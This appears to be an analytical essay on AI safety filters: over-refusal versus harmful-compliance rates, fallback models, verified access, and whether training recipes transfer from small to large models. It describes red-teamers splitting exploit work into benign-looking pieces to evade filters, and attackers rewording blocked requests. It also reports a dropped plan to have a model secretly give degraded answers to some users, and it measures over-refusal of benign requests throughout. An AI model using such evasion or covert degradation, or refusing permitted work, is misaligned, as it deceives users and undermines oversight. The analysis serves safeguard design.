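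Suppose the model's rates are 3% harmful compliance and 0.01% over-refusal, and the filter misses 5% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of benign ones. If their errors are independent, together they let through 0.15% of harmful requests and block 2.01% of benign ones. Training that eliminated the model's over-refusal would lower the combined rate of blocked benign requests only to 2%. An attack that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the filter, which would push the share of harmful requests let through above 0.15%.

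When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Users therefore lose less from a false alarm than they would from a refusal, which is a reason to make the filter stricter. If the Opus answer is worth four fifths as much to the user as Fable 5's, a false alarm loses them a fifth as much as a refusal would. With d = 4 and w = 0.1, the best false-alarm rate then rises from 7.7% to about 15%.

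The fallback also limits harm, because an attacker who triggers the filter gets at most the help Opus 4.8 would give. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, since the filter triggers consistently.

Anthropic also planned at first to have Fable 5 secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be developing a competing frontier model. After strong criticism, it switched to a visible fallback. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. An attacker who can see each block can keep rewording the request until it passes, which makes the filter worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

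**Later changes.** Anthropic adjusted the filters several times in 2026:

| Month | Change |
|---|---|
| July | A new classifier blocks the jailbreak that had led to US export controls in over 99% of cases |
| August | Biology blocks fall by about 85%, but dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stays blocked |
| September | Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs |
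| November | Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 |

The July figure comes from Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, and the August one from Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. For November, Help Net Security also reports reductions of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology.

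Fewer blocks could mean that the filter became looser, that it became better at recognising harmful requests, or that Anthropic changed its policy on what to block. The September change was partly a policy change, which reclassifies some requests from harmful to benign without improving the filter. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, and if the policy stayed the same, the filter became better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. But the number of blocks isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes correct blocks and depends on what users ask.

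### Requests that don't reveal intent

A company's security tester and a criminal can use exactly the same words to ask a model to find weaknesses in a program. If the model refuses this request with probability r, it refuses the tester with probability r and helps the criminal with probability 1 − r.

Suppose that a share a of benign requests and a share b of harmful ones use such ambiguous wording, and that the model sorts everything else perfectly. Then:

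- Over-refusal = a × r
- Harmful compliance = b × (1 − r)

With a = 2% and b = 10%, a model that always answers the ambiguous requests has 0% over-refusal and 10% harmful compliance. One that always refuses them has 2% and 0%. Every other choice of r lies on the straight line between these points, and no training can take the model below that line as long as it can only answer or refuse. (Safe completion can help by giving both people a partial answer.)

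The same limit holds when a request's wording only partly indicates whether it is harmful. The lowest possible sum of the two rates is 1 − D, where D is the total variation distance between benign and harmful requests. D is the largest gap that any set of texts can have between its share of the benign requests and its share of the harmful ones. In the example, D is 98%, so the sum can't fall below 2%.

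Benchmarks mostly don't show this floor, because their designers label each prompt as harmful or benign from its text and tend to leave out prompts they can't label. The harmful requests in the Safety Index, for example, have no legitimate use. A model could therefore score zero on both rates in a benchmark and still face the same dilemma with real users.

Attackers can also make harmful requests ambiguous on purpose. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside groups Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours trying to get it to reproduce known exploits and sent more than 6,500 requests. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, such as fixes and explanations, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. The filters blocked requests that stated the aim.

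Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers needed a second, weaker model to get one, and in three of those cases that model assembled the exploit from Fable's harmless-looking material. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get similar results without Fable, so the added danger may be small. But to stop the testers, a filter that judged each of those requests separately would also have had to block people who write security fixes.

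A developer can get past the floor by giving the system more information than the words of the request. Anthropic's rule on source code is a simple example. A defender usually has a program's source code, while an attacker is more likely to have only the compiled version, so the file type is weak evidence about the sender. Some people have good reasons to examine compiled programs.

Verified identity is stronger evidence. Anthropic lets vetted individuals and organisations apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. In the earlier example, suppose that 60% of the benign senders of ambiguous requests get verified but only 1% of the malicious ones do. The system answers everyone with verification and refuses everyone without it:

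- Over-refusal = 40% × 2% = 0.8%
- Harmful compliance = 1% × 10% = 0.1%

Suppose that without user verification, the lowest possible harmful-compliance rate at 0.8% over-refusal is 6%, and that verification lowers it to 0.1% at the same over-refusal rate, with no improvement in the model. These figures are invented, and they leave out some drawbacks of verification. A student or hobbyist may have no institution to vouch for them, and criminals can steal verified accounts.

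OpenAI also uses evidence about the account, but to make the model stricter. It trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and says this boundary covers more dual-use requests. It is also working on safeguards that use context from several conversations, which could help against attackers who split a task across them.

A user's claim of permission is much less useful because anyone can type it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. The older models in Campbell and colleagues' study of student cyber defenders made the opposite mistake and refused more often when users said they had permission.

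### From a small model to a large one

Searching for a training recipe on a small model is useful to a large developer only if the winning recipe also does well on the large model. The best direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a larger model with the method they had selected for each of ten alignment failures. The gains persisted in all ten cases.

This result supports only a narrow conclusion about safety training. The largest increase in model size, 4.7 times, was for power seeking. The jailbreak method was transferred only from Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to an Olmo model with 7 billion. The transfer is more impressive because it crossed model families, but both models are very small by current standards. The comparison also measured only resistance to harmful requests, so the method may have made the larger model refuse benign requests more often.

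Chen and colleagues also transferred just one method per failure. This shows that a good recipe can still help on a larger model, but a search also needs the ranking to hold. Lu and colleagues' experiments with contrastive refinement, which teaches a model to separate harmful requests from look-alikes before safety training, allow a small test of this:

| Recipe | Qwen2.5-1.5B: over-refusal / harmful compliance | Sum | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal / harmful compliance | Sum |
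|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 28% / 28% | 56 | 66% / 5% | 71 |
| With XSTest prompts added | 31% / 23% | 54 | 47% / 5% | 52 |
| With contrastive refinement | 17% / 19% | 36 | 29% / 6% | 35 |

With equal weights, the three recipes rank in the same order on both models. This is encouraging, although two rankings of three recipes would match by chance one time in six.

The operating points changed much more than the ranking. The refusals-only recipe gave an estimated d of 1.2 on both models, but over-refusal rose from 28% on the small model to 66% on the large one because the large model became far stricter. In a search with a 20% limit on over-refusal, contrastive refinement would pass on the small model, but all three recipes would fail on the large one. Contrastive refinement still transferred, in that it improved discrimination at both sizes.

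In other experiments, training choices that helped one model did not help another. In Gupta, Shah and Zhang's mixed training, selecting harmful requests at random kept discrimination slightly higher than selecting the hardest ones on the 8B model, but not on the 3B model. A search on the 3B model would therefore have given no reason to prefer random selection. Results can also differ between models of similar size. In the A3 experiments, hyperparameters that suited Qwen-2.5-7B badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B.

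Developers can reasonably use the small model to search for recipes that help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then reset the strictness on the large model. They will usually have to reset it anyway, because the larger model's harmful answers may do more damage and so call for a different weight on harmful compliance. If the search stored both rates for every recipe, developers can rank the recipes again with the new weight and choose several to try.

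Before relying on the small model's ranking of recipes, the developer can pick five recipes from different parts of that ranking and train both models with each. By chance, the five would rank in the same order on both models only once in 120 times. If a large run costs ten times as much as a small one, the five large runs cost as much as 50 small ones, about a third of the cost of a search with 150 small runs.

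Testing whether a training recipe reduces over-refusal requires harder benign prompts for a large model than for a small one. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a drop from 28% to 14% in the small model. But if the large model refuses only 0.1% of the same prompts, halving that rate would reduce refusals from about ten to five in a test with 10,000 prompts, which could easily be due to chance.
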